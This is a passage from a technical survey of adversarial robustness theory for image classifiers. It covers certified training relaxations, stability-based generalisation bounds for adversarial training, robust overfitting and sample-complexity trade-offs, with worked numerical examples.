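The semidefinite loss of Yin and colleagues subtracts a penalty from the margin. The penalty depends on the weights and on ε but not on the input, so one calculation serves the whole training set. It plays the same role as ε‖w‖₁ for a linear classifier. The disadvantage, as seen at (−3, 0), is that the full penalty applies even to an input that is far from any change in the hidden units.

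Jacobian regularisation is cheaper but gives up the guarantee. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, replace the loss within the perturbation set by its tangent at x. For cross-entropy and an ℓ∞ attack, the largest value on this tangent is at most

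ℓ(f(x), y) + ε‖J‖₁

where ‖J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. They then multiply the second term by an adjustable factor λ, because the full penalty may be too strong.

The tangent doesn't account for units that switch on further away. At x = (−0.2, 0) in the small network, both units are off, so the hinge loss and all the derivatives are zero, and the penalised loss is zero for every λ. But the adversary can move the input to (0.8, 1), where S is 1.8 and the loss is 0.3.

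Wu and Li trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and tested it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03. With no penalty, it classified 89.5% of unaltered test images and 70.3% of attacked ones correctly. With their strongest penalty, these figures rose to 92.8% and 88.7%. That penalty corresponds to λ = 1/6, well below what even the first-order bound requires. In the runs they plotted, the estimated worst-case loss nevertheless stayed below the penalised loss throughout training. The results show that the penalty helps when data are scarce and the attack is small, but they include no certificate or comparison with adversarial training.

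Wu and Li argue that their theory matches practice perfectly because they train on the loss they analyse. This is an advantage over analysing a surrogate and then training with PGD. However, the step from their loss to robust error is only approximate, whereas for an interval loss it is proven.

### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues used five relaxations to test whether a tighter bound trains a better network, as it should if looseness only reduced accuracy. Two relaxations combine the methods above. hBox uses intervals for units that may be on or off and keeps the exact linear relation for all others. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals up to the last layer and CROWN for the output.

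To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of test images each relaxation could certify against the attack radius, and computed the area under the curve. They then trained new networks on each relaxation and certified them with the same one, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
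|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

Intervals gave the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, a fully connected network on clothing images, CROWN-IBP (R) did better by 0.7 points.

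The comparison with hBox suggests that optimisation is the cause. For any network, hBox provably certifies every example that intervals certify, so it would do at least as well as intervals if training found the best weights for each relaxation. On MNIST it does 3 points worse, so gradient descent must be finding worse weights with hBox.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. For example, for an input x between −1 and 1 and a weight w, ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w) is always 0. When w is just below 1, the unit may be on or off, so hBox bounds the two copies separately and gives a lower bound of −1 − w, or nearly −2. From w = 1 onwards, the unit is always on, and the lower bound jumps to the exact value of 0. The gradient just below 1 favours a smaller w, so it leads training away from the better bound.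 The interval bound has no jump at w = 1, but it is looser from there on because it stays at −2.

The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move a distance δ along a line, the interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ's slope λ is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and each further layer combines many such ratios. With two hidden layers of 100 units, DeepZ's bound can, in the worst case, be a ratio of polynomials in δ of degree 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

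A controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues supports the claim that discontinuous bounds can harm training. They loosened interval bounds by widening every interval by ω at both ends before each ReLU. In other versions, the widening varied between 0 and ω and jumped as the bounds changed, which made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. At ω = 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST test images. The discontinuous version with the fewest jumps certified 78.3%, so the benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from discontinuity. With 300 times as many jumps, the figure fell to 24.9%. At ω = 0.01, all versions reached about 86%.

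The two properties explain why every tighter relaxation has trouble matching intervals, but not how those relaxations rank against each other. CROWN-IBP (R) has both faults and is looser than DeepZ, which has only one, yet CROWN-IBP (R) did better in all six settings. The severity of each fault must therefore matter, and a yes-or-no table doesn't show it. When the relaxations were modified to remove one fault, another usually got worse, and none of the modified versions beat intervals.

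A surrogate's quality depends on how easy it is to optimise as well as how tight it is. Only tightness and computing time matter when checking a finished network, because its weights no longer change. Researchers therefore often train with interval bounds and then verify with a much tighter method.

### Combining attacks with bounds

Early interval training had to be introduced gradually, raising ε over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting the weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Later methods combine the certified loss with an attack. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* describes two leading examples, MTL-IBP and SABR.

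MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of two losses, α times the interval loss plus 1 − α times the loss at PGD's output. In the small network at (0, 0), PGD can find the worst point (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. With α = 0.1, the average is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.7, much closer to the true worst-case loss than the interval loss of 2.5 is. SABR applies interval propagation to a small box around the attack's output. If the box is a tenth as wide as the full perturbation set, covering x₁ from 0.8 to 1 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1, both units stay active and the interval loss over the box is also 0.7.

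Neither number is a guaranteed upper bound. If PGD returned the original input, where the loss is 0, the MTL-IBP average would be 0.25, half the true worst-case loss. The guarantee comes from a separate verifier that checks the network after training. These methods use the interval term to make the network easy to verify, and α or the size of the box controls how much accuracy the network loses as a result.

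*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* compared these methods with plain interval training and CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that moves from CROWN-IBP (R) to interval bounds during training. Instead of reporting one hand-picked setting per method, as earlier comparisons had, it ran 300 automated trials per method and benchmark and recorded the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy found. For the final results, the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

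Better tuning changed how the training methods ranked. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6% in ordinary accuracy over its best published results, and SABR gained more than 1% in both ordinary and certified accuracy. SABR was generally best where ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin.

At a radius of 8/255, there has been little progress since interval training began in 2018. All four methods contributed to the best combinations, and the older two did better at higher ordinary accuracies. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, had already suggested that the methods converge to the same certified accuracy at this radius.

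The published figures are also too optimistic. Researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set, which invalidates the 1.2-point guarantee for fresh images. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* chose settings on held-out training images instead, every method's results on CIFAR-10 got worse. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, since a fifth of the training data was held out.

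## Does the training procedure affect how well robustness carries over to new data?

Yes, the step size, the number of steps and how the attack changes with the model can all matter. The complexity bounds above can't show this because they cover every classifier in a class, including those that training never reaches. Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. The known stability bounds are much weaker for adversarial training than for ordinary training because a worst-case loss may not be smooth.

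### Why a stable algorithm generalises

An algorithm has uniform stability s if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most s, averaged over the algorithm's random choices. The expected generalisation gap is then at most s.

The bound follows from comparing two models, one trained on all n examples and the other trained with example i replaced by a fresh one. The second model was not trained on example i, so its loss on that example equals the risk on average. The two training sets differ in only one example, so the two models' losses on example i differ by at most s on average. Averaging the first model's losses over i gives its training loss, which therefore differs from the risk by at most s on average. The argument works for any loss, so applying it to the worst-case loss bounds the robust generalisation gap.

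In 2016, Hardt, Recht and Singer applied stability to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one randomly chosen example at a time. They compared two runs of SGD with the same starting weights and random choices, on training sets that differ in one example. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, its slope is at most L, and its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. If the step size α is at most 1/β, a step on a shared example can't move the two runs' weights further apart. In one dimension, the two gradients differ by between 0 and β times the distance between the weights, so the step removes between none and all of that distance.

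Only the differing example can separate the runs. A step on it adds at most 2αL to the distance, since each run moves by at most αL. SGD picks that example once in n steps on average, so after T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, and the loss differs by at most L times as much:

expected generalisation gap ≤ 2L²αT/n

With L = 1, α = 0.01, 10,000 steps and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.004. The bound increases with the step size and the number of steps, and decreases with the number of examples.

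### How a kink separates two runs

A maximum of smooth functions need not be smooth. Take f(x) = θx and use the output itself as the loss. The largest value over inputs within ε of x is

θx + ε|θ|

This has a kink at θ = 0, where the slope jumps from x − ε to x + ε. Suppose x = 0, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, and the two runs are at θ = 0.001 and θ = −0.001. One step on the same example moves them to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. With a smooth convex loss and a small enough step, the distance can't grow.

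In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) identify two places where such kinks arise. One is where the model fits an example almost perfectly, so the loss is flat around the input and no direction of attack is better than another. The other is at certain weights, such as θ = 0 here, where the worst-case loss has a kink regardless of the data. In linear regression with a Euclidean attack, the kinks lie where all the weights are zero or the prediction is exact. With an ℓ∞ attack, there is generally a kink wherever any single weight is zero, so training is more likely to reach one.

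For convex losses, Xing and colleagues bound the expected distance between the runs by a quantity of order

Lα√T + LαT/n

The first term has no counterpart in ordinary training and does not shrink with n. They also construct a smooth loss for which adversarial training reaches a distance of order α√T once T is at least n. For smaller T, the distance is multiplied by T/n, because the runs stay identical until SGD first picks the differing example.

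Very small steps can make both terms shrink to zero as n grows. With T = n² and α = n^(−3/2), the distance and the optimisation error are both of order 1/√n. For 50,000 examples, however, this requires 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes through the data, which Xing and colleagues acknowledge is impractical.

### A bound that depends on the size of the attack

The term Lα√T stays the same as ε approaches zero, even though adversarial training then turns into ordinary training. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, fix this by measuring how far the worst-case loss is from being smooth. They call a function h η-approximately smooth if, for any two sets of weights,

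‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η

The extra η allows for jumps in the gradient. To find η for a worst-case loss, let x₁ and x₂ be the worst inputs for the two sets of weights. Both lie within ε of x, so they are at most 2ε apart. If the weight gradient changes by at most K per unit of change in the input, moving from x₁ to x₂ changes it by at most 2Kε, so η = 2Kε. In the example with f(x) = θx, K is 1 and the slope jumps by exactly 2ε.

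A step on a shared example can now add αη to the distance. Over T steps, the bound becomes

expected robust generalisation gap ≤ 2LKεαT + 2L²αT/n

The second term is the ordinary bound. The first term grows with the attack size and the number of steps but doesn't shrink with n. With K = 1, ε = 8/255 and the other numbers as before, the second term is still 0.004, but the first is about 6.3.

Neither bound is always better. The ε-dependent term in the distance, 2KεαT, is below Lα√T only while T is less than (L/(2Kε))², ignoring constants. If K = L and ε = 8/255, that is about 250 steps. Xiao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the distance of order εα√T, which leaves a factor of √T between their two bounds. T moves of the same length add up to T times that length if they all point the same way, but only √T times if they are perpendicular. (Their lower bound omits the factor T/n for runs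 shorter than n steps, so it can't hold there.)

More data is still useful despite the term without n. T steps keep the weights within αLT of their starting point, and for a network with m weights, the losses over this ball have a complexity of order √(m/n), up to factors that don't depend on n. For fixed T and α, the true gap therefore goes to zero as n grows, though for a network with millions of weights this may take far more data than anyone has. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern the distance between weights, because two distant sets of weights can have nearly the same risk.

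### Does a weaker attack make training less stable?

Both groups extend their bounds to attacks that miss the worst input by up to Δε. This error adds a term of order KΔεαT to the distance, and Xiao and colleagues infer that training with weak attacks generalises worse. When Xing and colleagues added random errors to the exact attack in a linear regression simulation, the generalisation gap widened.

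The inference fails for some weak attacks. An attack that returns each input unchanged has Δε = ε for examples whose worst input lies on the edge of the perturbation set. But training with this attack is the same as ordinary training, so the distance between the runs is at most 2αLT/n. Under the assumptions above, the worst-case loss also has a slope of at most L in the weights, so even the robust generalisation gap is at most 2L²αT/n. The model's robust risk may be high, but it is similar on training data and new data.

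### How much this explains about robust overfitting

Xiao and colleagues offer the ε term as an explanation of robust overfitting. They add the optimisation error of SGD to the generalisation bound, which gives

excess robust risk ≤ 2LKεαT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Early in training, the third term is large and falls with each step. Later, the first term dominates and the bound rises. With D = 1 and the other numbers as before, the bound is lowest after about 400 steps, compared with about 16,000 for ordinary training.

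The bound on the generalisation gap also gives a reason for two common remedies. Early stopping lowers the bound by limiting T. With a fixed step size, averaging the weights over the whole run halves it, because the bound on the distance between the runs grows steadily and so averages half its final value.

In experiments with a fixed step size, Xiao and colleagues found that robust test accuracy declined faster for larger ε, which is consistent with the bound. But the bound doesn't explain the timing of robust overfitting well under the usual schedule, where the step size is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. With a varying step size, the sum of all the step sizes replaces αT in the bound. About 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 epochs, yet robust overfitting sets in at around epoch 100, after which the generalisation bound grows by only about 5%.

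ReLU networks also violate the assumptions of convexity and smoothness. For non-convex losses and step sizes that shrink as 1/t, Xing and colleagues prove a bound of order (T/n)^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The bound is small only if T is much less than n, so SGD would have to stop before completing one pass through the data.

### Later stability bounds

Uniform stability covers the worst possible pair of training sets, whereas on-average stability averages over training sets drawn from the data distribution, so its bounds can be smaller for easier data. Kuzborskij and Lampert gave such bounds for ordinary SGD in 2018, and *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) applies the approach to adversarial training. Averaging doesn't necessarily remove the ε term. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) uses on-average stability for a network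 of learners that train together on convex losses, and its bound still grows with ε and the sum of the step sizes.

*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Tian and Mao, 2025) gives a bound that doesn't require special assumptions about the worst-case loss. The bound depends on a property of the perturbations that Tian and Mao call expansiveness, and they attribute robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. For f(x) = θx, the sign makes PGD move the input up when θ = 0.001 and equally far down when θ = −0.001. A step proportional to the gradient would barely move the input in either case. However, the exact worst-case input jumps in the same way as PGD's, so a smoother attack is weaker in this example.

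To smooth the training path, Xing and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and the input before computing each attack, which makes training unlikely to land on a kink. For linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss with Gaussian inputs, they prove that with this noise and small enough steps, the term of order α√T is multiplied by a factor that goes to zero as n grows. In a simulated regression with 1,000 examples, they measured the ratio of the change in the gradient between steps to the change in the weights. Noise mainly reduced the largest values of this ratio, lowering its 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234 but its average only from 179 to 168.

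Early stopping raises another problem because it picks one set of weights from the run after looking at how they perform. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, bound the largest generalisation gap over all the weights that training visits. They study general losses without an adversary. For smooth convex losses, their stability parameter for a whole run of T steps on n examples is of order T²/n. Ignoring constants, this exceeds 1 after 224 steps with 50,000 examples.

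### Updating the model and the attack together

Adversarial training usually runs several attack steps before each weight update. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, compare two extreme versions of a min-max algorithm. Gradient descent ascent (GDA) updates the learner and the adversary at the same time, with one gradient step each, while GDmax solves the inner maximisation fully before each step of the learner.

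If the loss is strongly convex for the learner and strongly concave for the opponent, both methods have a generalisation gap of order 1/n. Without strong curvature, GDA's bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The loss θδ from the section on imperfect attacks shows why when θ and δ are unbounded. A simultaneous step changes θ to θ − αδ and δ to δ + αθ, which multiplies the distance between any two runs by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

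When the loss is non-convex for the learner but strongly concave for the opponent, Farnia and Ozdaglar's bounds suggest that GDA generalises better than GDmax if both players use similar step sizes. Their non-convex experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data.

This probably does not carry over to image classifiers. Xing and colleagues point out that the two min-max problems differ, since a GAN has one opponent network for all examples, while adversarial training has a separate perturbation for each. Strong concavity would also remove the kinks, because the worst input would move smoothly with the weights. The bound for GDmax would then return to order αT/n for convex losses, and Xiao and colleagues object that this doesn't match how poorly robustness generalises in practice.

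### When a small generalisation gap misleads

A shared opponent can also make the generalisation gap a poor measure of success. Suppose a learner chooses between two models, and the opponent then chooses one vector v of length at most 1 for the whole data set. Model A's loss on an example z is v·z, where z has 100 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Model B's loss is always 0.5.

Over the whole distribution, v·z averages zero for every v, so A's risk is 0. On a sample of 100 examples, the opponent can point v along the sample mean, which has a length of about 1, so A's empirical risk is about 1. B's risk is 0.5 both on the sample and over the whole distribution, so its generalisation gap is zero. The learner therefore picks B, although B's risk over the whole distribution is 0.5 higher than A's.

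In *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) propose using the primal gap instead, which is the model's risk minus the lowest risk of any model. In the example, B's primal gap is 0.5. If the loss is concave in the opponent's variable, they bound the primal gap of an algorithm with stability s by a term of order √s plus a term of order 1/√n.

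In ordinary learning, a fixed model's empirical risk equals its true risk on average, so the lowest empirical risk can't exceed the lowest true risk on average. This also holds for adversarial training when the adversary picks a separate perturbation for each example. Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore say the usual measure can remain valid in adversarial training. Their warning would apply if the adversary had to use the same perturbation on every image.

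### Following the spread of the weights during training

PAC-Bayesian bounds describe the result of training by a probability distribution over weights, the posterior Q, instead of a single model. They compare it with a prior P, a distribution fixed before anyone sees the data. If the worst-case loss lies between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

average of R over Q ≤ average of Rₙ over Q + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/b + bC²/(8n)

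Here b is a positive number fixed in advance, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. With C = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 100 adds about 0.03 to the training loss at the best b. A divergence of 100,000 adds 1, so the bound is uninformative.

In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang track how such a posterior changes during adversarial training. They assume that it is Gaussian and that the loss is roughly quadratic near the posterior's centre. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ and the weights have variance σ², the variance raises the average training loss by ½λσ². Reducing the variance makes this increase smaller but the divergence larger.

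They also assume that the curvature and the noise in SGD's gradients have the same main directions. Once the spread has settled, then

λσ² = αγ / [(1 − κ)(2 − αλ/(1 + κ))]

where γ is the variance of the gradient noise and κ is the momentum, the share of the previous step's velocity that carries over. The spread settles only if λ is below 2(1 + κ)/α. With κ = 0.9, this limit is 38 at a step size of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01.

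In their account, large steps at first keep training out of sharply curved regions. When the step size drops tenfold, λσ² falls by roughly the same factor and robust test error decreases. Training then moves into regions of higher curvature, which lowers the training loss further but gradually raises λσ² again. This pattern fits the timing of robust overfitting better than a sum of step sizes does.

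Xu and Zhang tested the account by training networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Between epochs 100 and 150 of adversarial training, the largest curvatures quadrupled, the gradient noise doubled, and their estimate of the variance term rose along with robust test error. In ordinary training, both curvature and noise fell almost to zero after the last drop in step size. Both grew less under adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against small harmful changes to the weights.

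Their formula suggests that gradient noise may matter more than curvature. Raising the curvature fourfold, from 10% to 40% of its limit, increases λσ² by only half, whereas doubling the noise doubles it.

These quantities rise and fall together in the measurements, but that does not give a numerical guarantee. Xu and Zhang estimate curvature in at most the 20 most curved directions for a network with millions of weights, and they leave several terms of the bound out of the diagnosis. They also hold each perturbation fixed when computing the curvature, so they ignore the jumps in the worst input that, according to the stability bounds, cause robust overfitting.

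## How do sample size and loss quality interact in a single bound?

The more closely a loss follows robust error, the more training examples it takes for a useful bound on new data. A loss that falls from 1 to 0 over a narrow range of margins penalises fewer correctly classified examples, but its steep slope multiplies the complexity term. More data can offset the steep slope, but it can't make up for a weak attack.

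### One parameter for the adversary and the loss

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, avoid the search for perturbations altogether. They assume that the score h(x) changes by at most B times the distance the input moves. An adversary who moves the input by up to ε can then lower the margin by at most ζ = Bε. Their loss depends only on the unaltered input:

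max(0, 2 − y·h(x)/ζ)

If the adversary can fool the classifier at x, the margin there is at most ζ, so the loss is at least 1. The average loss is therefore never below the robust error, as with a certified bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class H satisfies

robust error ≤ average training loss + (2/ζ)·Rad(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here Rad(H) is the ordinary complexity of the scores, so the proof doesn't need adversarial complexity.

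Bertolace and colleagues point out that a larger ζ makes the loss looser but reduces the number of examples needed. However, the learner can't choose ζ freely, because ζ depends on the adversary. As the adversary gets weaker, ζ shrinks and the complexity term grows without limit. With a complexity of 0.01 and ζ = 0.01, the term is 2, so the bound is useless when the adversary is very weak.

The published proof has a gap, since it applies a theorem for losses between 0 and 1 to a loss with no upper limit. At a margin of −ζ, for example, the loss is 3. Capping the loss at 1 fixes this. The capped loss never exceeds the original, so the bound still holds as stated.

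They also claim a version that holds for all ζ up to some limit at once, which would let a learner choose the adversary after training. Its proof replaces each ζ with a slightly smaller value from a fixed list. But robust error is lower at the smaller value, so bounding it there doesn't bound it at ζ.

For linear classifiers, they minimise the uncapped loss by linear programming. Their guarantee for this method is vacuous because the loss is never below 1. The guarantee assumes input coordinates of size at most 1, weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and attacks of size 1, so no margin can exceed 1. Their experiments use much smaller attacks, of 0.05 to 0.2. Under attack, the method did better than FGSM, PGD and TRADES training at telling 3s from 8s on MNIST and aeroplanes from dogs on CIFAR-10. FGSM already finds the worst input for a linear score, so a better search for attacks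 can't explain the advantage over FGSM training.

### Separating the two roles

Setting the width of the slope with a second parameter, γ, solves both problems with ζ. The loss is then 1 for margins up to ζ, falls linearly to 0 at ζ + γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. This is the ramp loss from the first section, applied to the margin left after the adversary reduces it by the full ζ. The capped loss of Bertolace and colleagues is the special case γ = ζ.

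The bound follows in three steps. An example on which the adversary can succeed has a margin of at most ζ and a loss of 1, so robust error is at most the average loss over the distribution. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the standard theorem bounds this average by the training loss, plus twice the complexity of the losses, plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). (The last term lacks the earlier factor of 3 because the complexity here is an average over possible training sets, which removes one source of chance variation.) Finally, as with the earlier ramp loss, Talagrand's lemma limits the complexity of the losses to 1/γ times that of the margins. The margins have the same complexity as the scores, because multiplying a random sign by a label of ±1 gives another random sign. Hence

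robust error ≤ training loss + (2/γ)·Rad(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Suppose the complexity is 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, the middle term is 0.2 for γ = 0.1 and 0.04 for γ = 0.5. Reducing it to 0.04 with γ = 0.1 takes 250,000 examples, because a slope five times as steep requires 25 times as much data. The last term is only 0.012 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

A wide slope pays for its smaller complexity term with a higher training loss. Suppose the training margins, after subtracting ζ, run evenly from 0 to 1. The classifier then makes no robust mistakes on the training set, but its average loss is γ/2:

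| γ | Training loss | Loss + complexity term, n = 10,000 | Loss + complexity term, n = 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The best width γ is 2/n^(1/4), which is 0.2 for 10,000 examples and about 0.09 for 250,000. At the best width, the sum of the two terms is also 2/n^(1/4), so halving the sum takes 16 times as much data. With a fixed width, the sum never falls below γ/2, however large n is.

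The bound assumes the learner fixes γ before seeing the data. To choose γ afterwards, one can use a list of widths, each equal to the previous one divided by 1.1, and require the bound to hold for all of them. The argument Bertolace and colleagues used for ζ works here because robust error doesn't depend on γ. For γ = 0.1, a largest width of 1 and 10,000 examples, this raises the complexity term by 10% and adds about another 0.018 to the bound.

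Overestimating ζ raises the training loss, and more data doesn't undo this. In the three-coordinate example, the adversary can lower the margin of 0.25 by 0.1, while the crude certificate gives a bound of 0.15 on this reduction. With γ = 0.2, the loss is 0.25 using the true reduction and 0.5 using the crude bound.

### Why data can't replace a better attack

The inner gap, Gₙ(f), enters the organising inequality without a factor that depends on n. Suppose that training uses an attack instead of ζ, and that the attack overestimates every worst-case margin by 0.02. The margins computed by the attack still run from 0 to 1, but the true ones run from −0.02 to 0.98. The training losses in the table stay the same, even though an adversary can now succeed on 2% of the training examples.

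The inner gap is exactly 0.02 for every width in the table. With more data, the learner can narrow the slope and bring the visible part of the bound towards zero, but the full bound only approaches 0.02. To get below that, the learner needs an attack that finds the missed mistakes and then training that removes them.

### Making the inner problem solvable with a penalty

For smooth networks and small perturbations, the inner gap can be made tiny and measured. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the fixed perturbation set and charge the adversary for distance. For each example, the attack maximises

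loss at x′ − λ·½‖x′ − x‖²

where λ is the penalty (they write it as γ). If the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and λ is larger than L, the quadratic charge outweighs any upward curve in the loss. The expression is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient steps reach quickly.

If the loss on a one-dimensional input after a shift of d is 0.5 + d + d², then L = 2. With λ = 4, the attack maximises 0.5 + d − d², which peaks at d = 0.5, and each gradient step of size 0.25 halves the distance to the peak. With λ = 1, the expression grows without bound as d increases, so it has no peak. With λ = 10, the peak is at d = 0.125. A large penalty therefore makes the problem easy, but training then uses only small perturbations.

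Wang and colleagues had to assume strong concavity for their convergence bound, but here the penalty provides it. Sinha and colleagues prove a similar result, in which an inexact search leaves a fixed error in the weight gradient that more training steps don't remove. The learner can reduce this error with a few more attack steps. The learner can also use the gradient at the attack's output to bound how far the attack falls short of the maximum, since the shortfall is at most the gradient's squared length divided by 2(λ − L).

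The guarantee changes as well. The adversary may now shift the whole data distribution, as long as the average cost, ½‖x′ − x‖², is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.02, for instance, it can move every input by 0.2, or 4% of the inputs by 1 and leave the rest alone. With high probability, the average loss after any such shift is at most

λρ + average penalised training loss + sampling term

This holds because the loss at x′ is at most the penalised maximum for x plus λ times the transport cost from x to x′. If an adversary can move each input by up to ε, the transport cost is at most ε²/2 per input, so the bound with ρ = ε²/2 also applies to the robust risk.

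If every training point were like the one-dimensional example, the penalised loss with λ = 4 would be 0.75. Against shifts of 0.5, the first two terms add up to 1.25, which equals the loss at d = 0.5. Against shifts of 0.2, they add up to 0.83, while the true loss is 0.74. The certificate is therefore tightest at the level of robustness the penalised attack reaches on the training set.

ReLU networks don't qualify, because their slope jumps at the kinks. Sinha and colleagues used a smooth activation instead, and on MNIST the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Against small perturbations, the resulting network matched or beat networks trained with FGSM and PGD, but it did worse against large ones.

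The sampling term scales roughly as the square root of the number of weights divided by n. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they omit it from their plots of the certificate.

### Optimisation, sampling and width in one theorem

In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023), Li and Telgarsky prove that, for any data distribution, adversarial training can get arbitrarily close to the lowest robust risk of any classifier. They assume the attack always finds the worst input. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only that layer. Training stops before the weights move far from their random starting values.

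Let Z be any reference network whose weights are within a distance D of the starting point. After t steps of size η, the robust risk exceeds a number slightly above the reference network's risk by at most the order of

D²/(ηt) + sD(d + √(τm))/√n + sD^(4/3)·d^(1/3)/m^(1/6)

up to logarithmic factors. Here s is a fixed scale for the network's output, d is the number of input coordinates, and τ is the Euclidean length of the largest perturbation. The part with t is the optimisation error, and the part with n is the sampling error. The remaining part is there because the proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is only accurate when the network is wide.

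Increasing the width therefore reduces one error but, when there is an adversary, increases the sampling error. Without an adversary, τ is zero and the sampling error doesn't depend on the width. With perturbations of a fixed size, doubling the width of a wide network requires about twice as many examples to keep the sampling error the same.

To come within a given tolerance of the lowest robust risk, the width must grow as the inverse eighth power of the tolerance and the number of examples as the inverse tenth. Halving the tolerance then takes 256 times the width and 1,024 times the data, compared with 4 times the data when there is no adversary. These figures assume that the same reference network is good enough for both tolerances, but a smaller tolerance may need a more complex one. They are upper bounds, so real training may need far less.

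The theorem bounds robust risk under a convex loss, which doesn't always control robust error. Li and Telgarsky solve this by choosing the classification threshold after training. The logistic loss at a score adds up small penalties, one for each threshold on the wrong side of the score, so the robust risk is a weighted total of robust errors over all thresholds. If the total is close to its minimum, at least one threshold must give nearly the lowest robust error. For logistic loss,

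excess robust error at the best threshold ≤ 1.22 × √(excess robust risk)

An excess robust error of 0.1 therefore requires an excess risk of about 0.007. Because of the square root, halving the excess robust error means cutting the excess risk to a quarter, which by this bound takes about a million times as much data.

### How large should the network be?

A network that is too small can't represent a good robust classifier, however many examples it is trained on. The organising inequality has no separate term for this error, since it shows up as a high training loss. Comparing the trained network with the best possible classifier gives the error its own term. The excess robust risk is then the gap in robust risk between the trained network and the best network in its class, plus the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier. Only the second gap depends purely on capacity.

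Li and Telgarsky cite evidence that larger models can help or hurt robust generalisation. Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks had lower robust test error, and that small networks under adversarial training predicted a single class for every image. But other researchers showed that too many parameters can hurt robust generalisation in linear regression. A simple model already fits such data, so extra parameters increase the sampling error without any offsetting benefit.

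Mądry and colleagues also found that width helped more when the perturbations were small. This fits the term √(τm), which grows more slowly with width when the perturbation is smaller. It isn't strong evidence for the theorem, though, because their networks were deep and training moved the weights far from their starting values.

### Noisy labels and the shape of the loss

When some labels are wrong, a convex loss can give a worse guarantee than a capped one. In *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) study linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the exact worst perturbation. They allow any relationship between inputs and labels and write OPT for the lowest robust error of any linear classifier. For Euclidean attacks, they prove that adversarial training with cross-entropy or hinge loss reaches a robust error of order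 √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. With a sigmoidal loss, which never exceeds 2, they get order OPT. If OPT is 1%, the two bounds are 10% and 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

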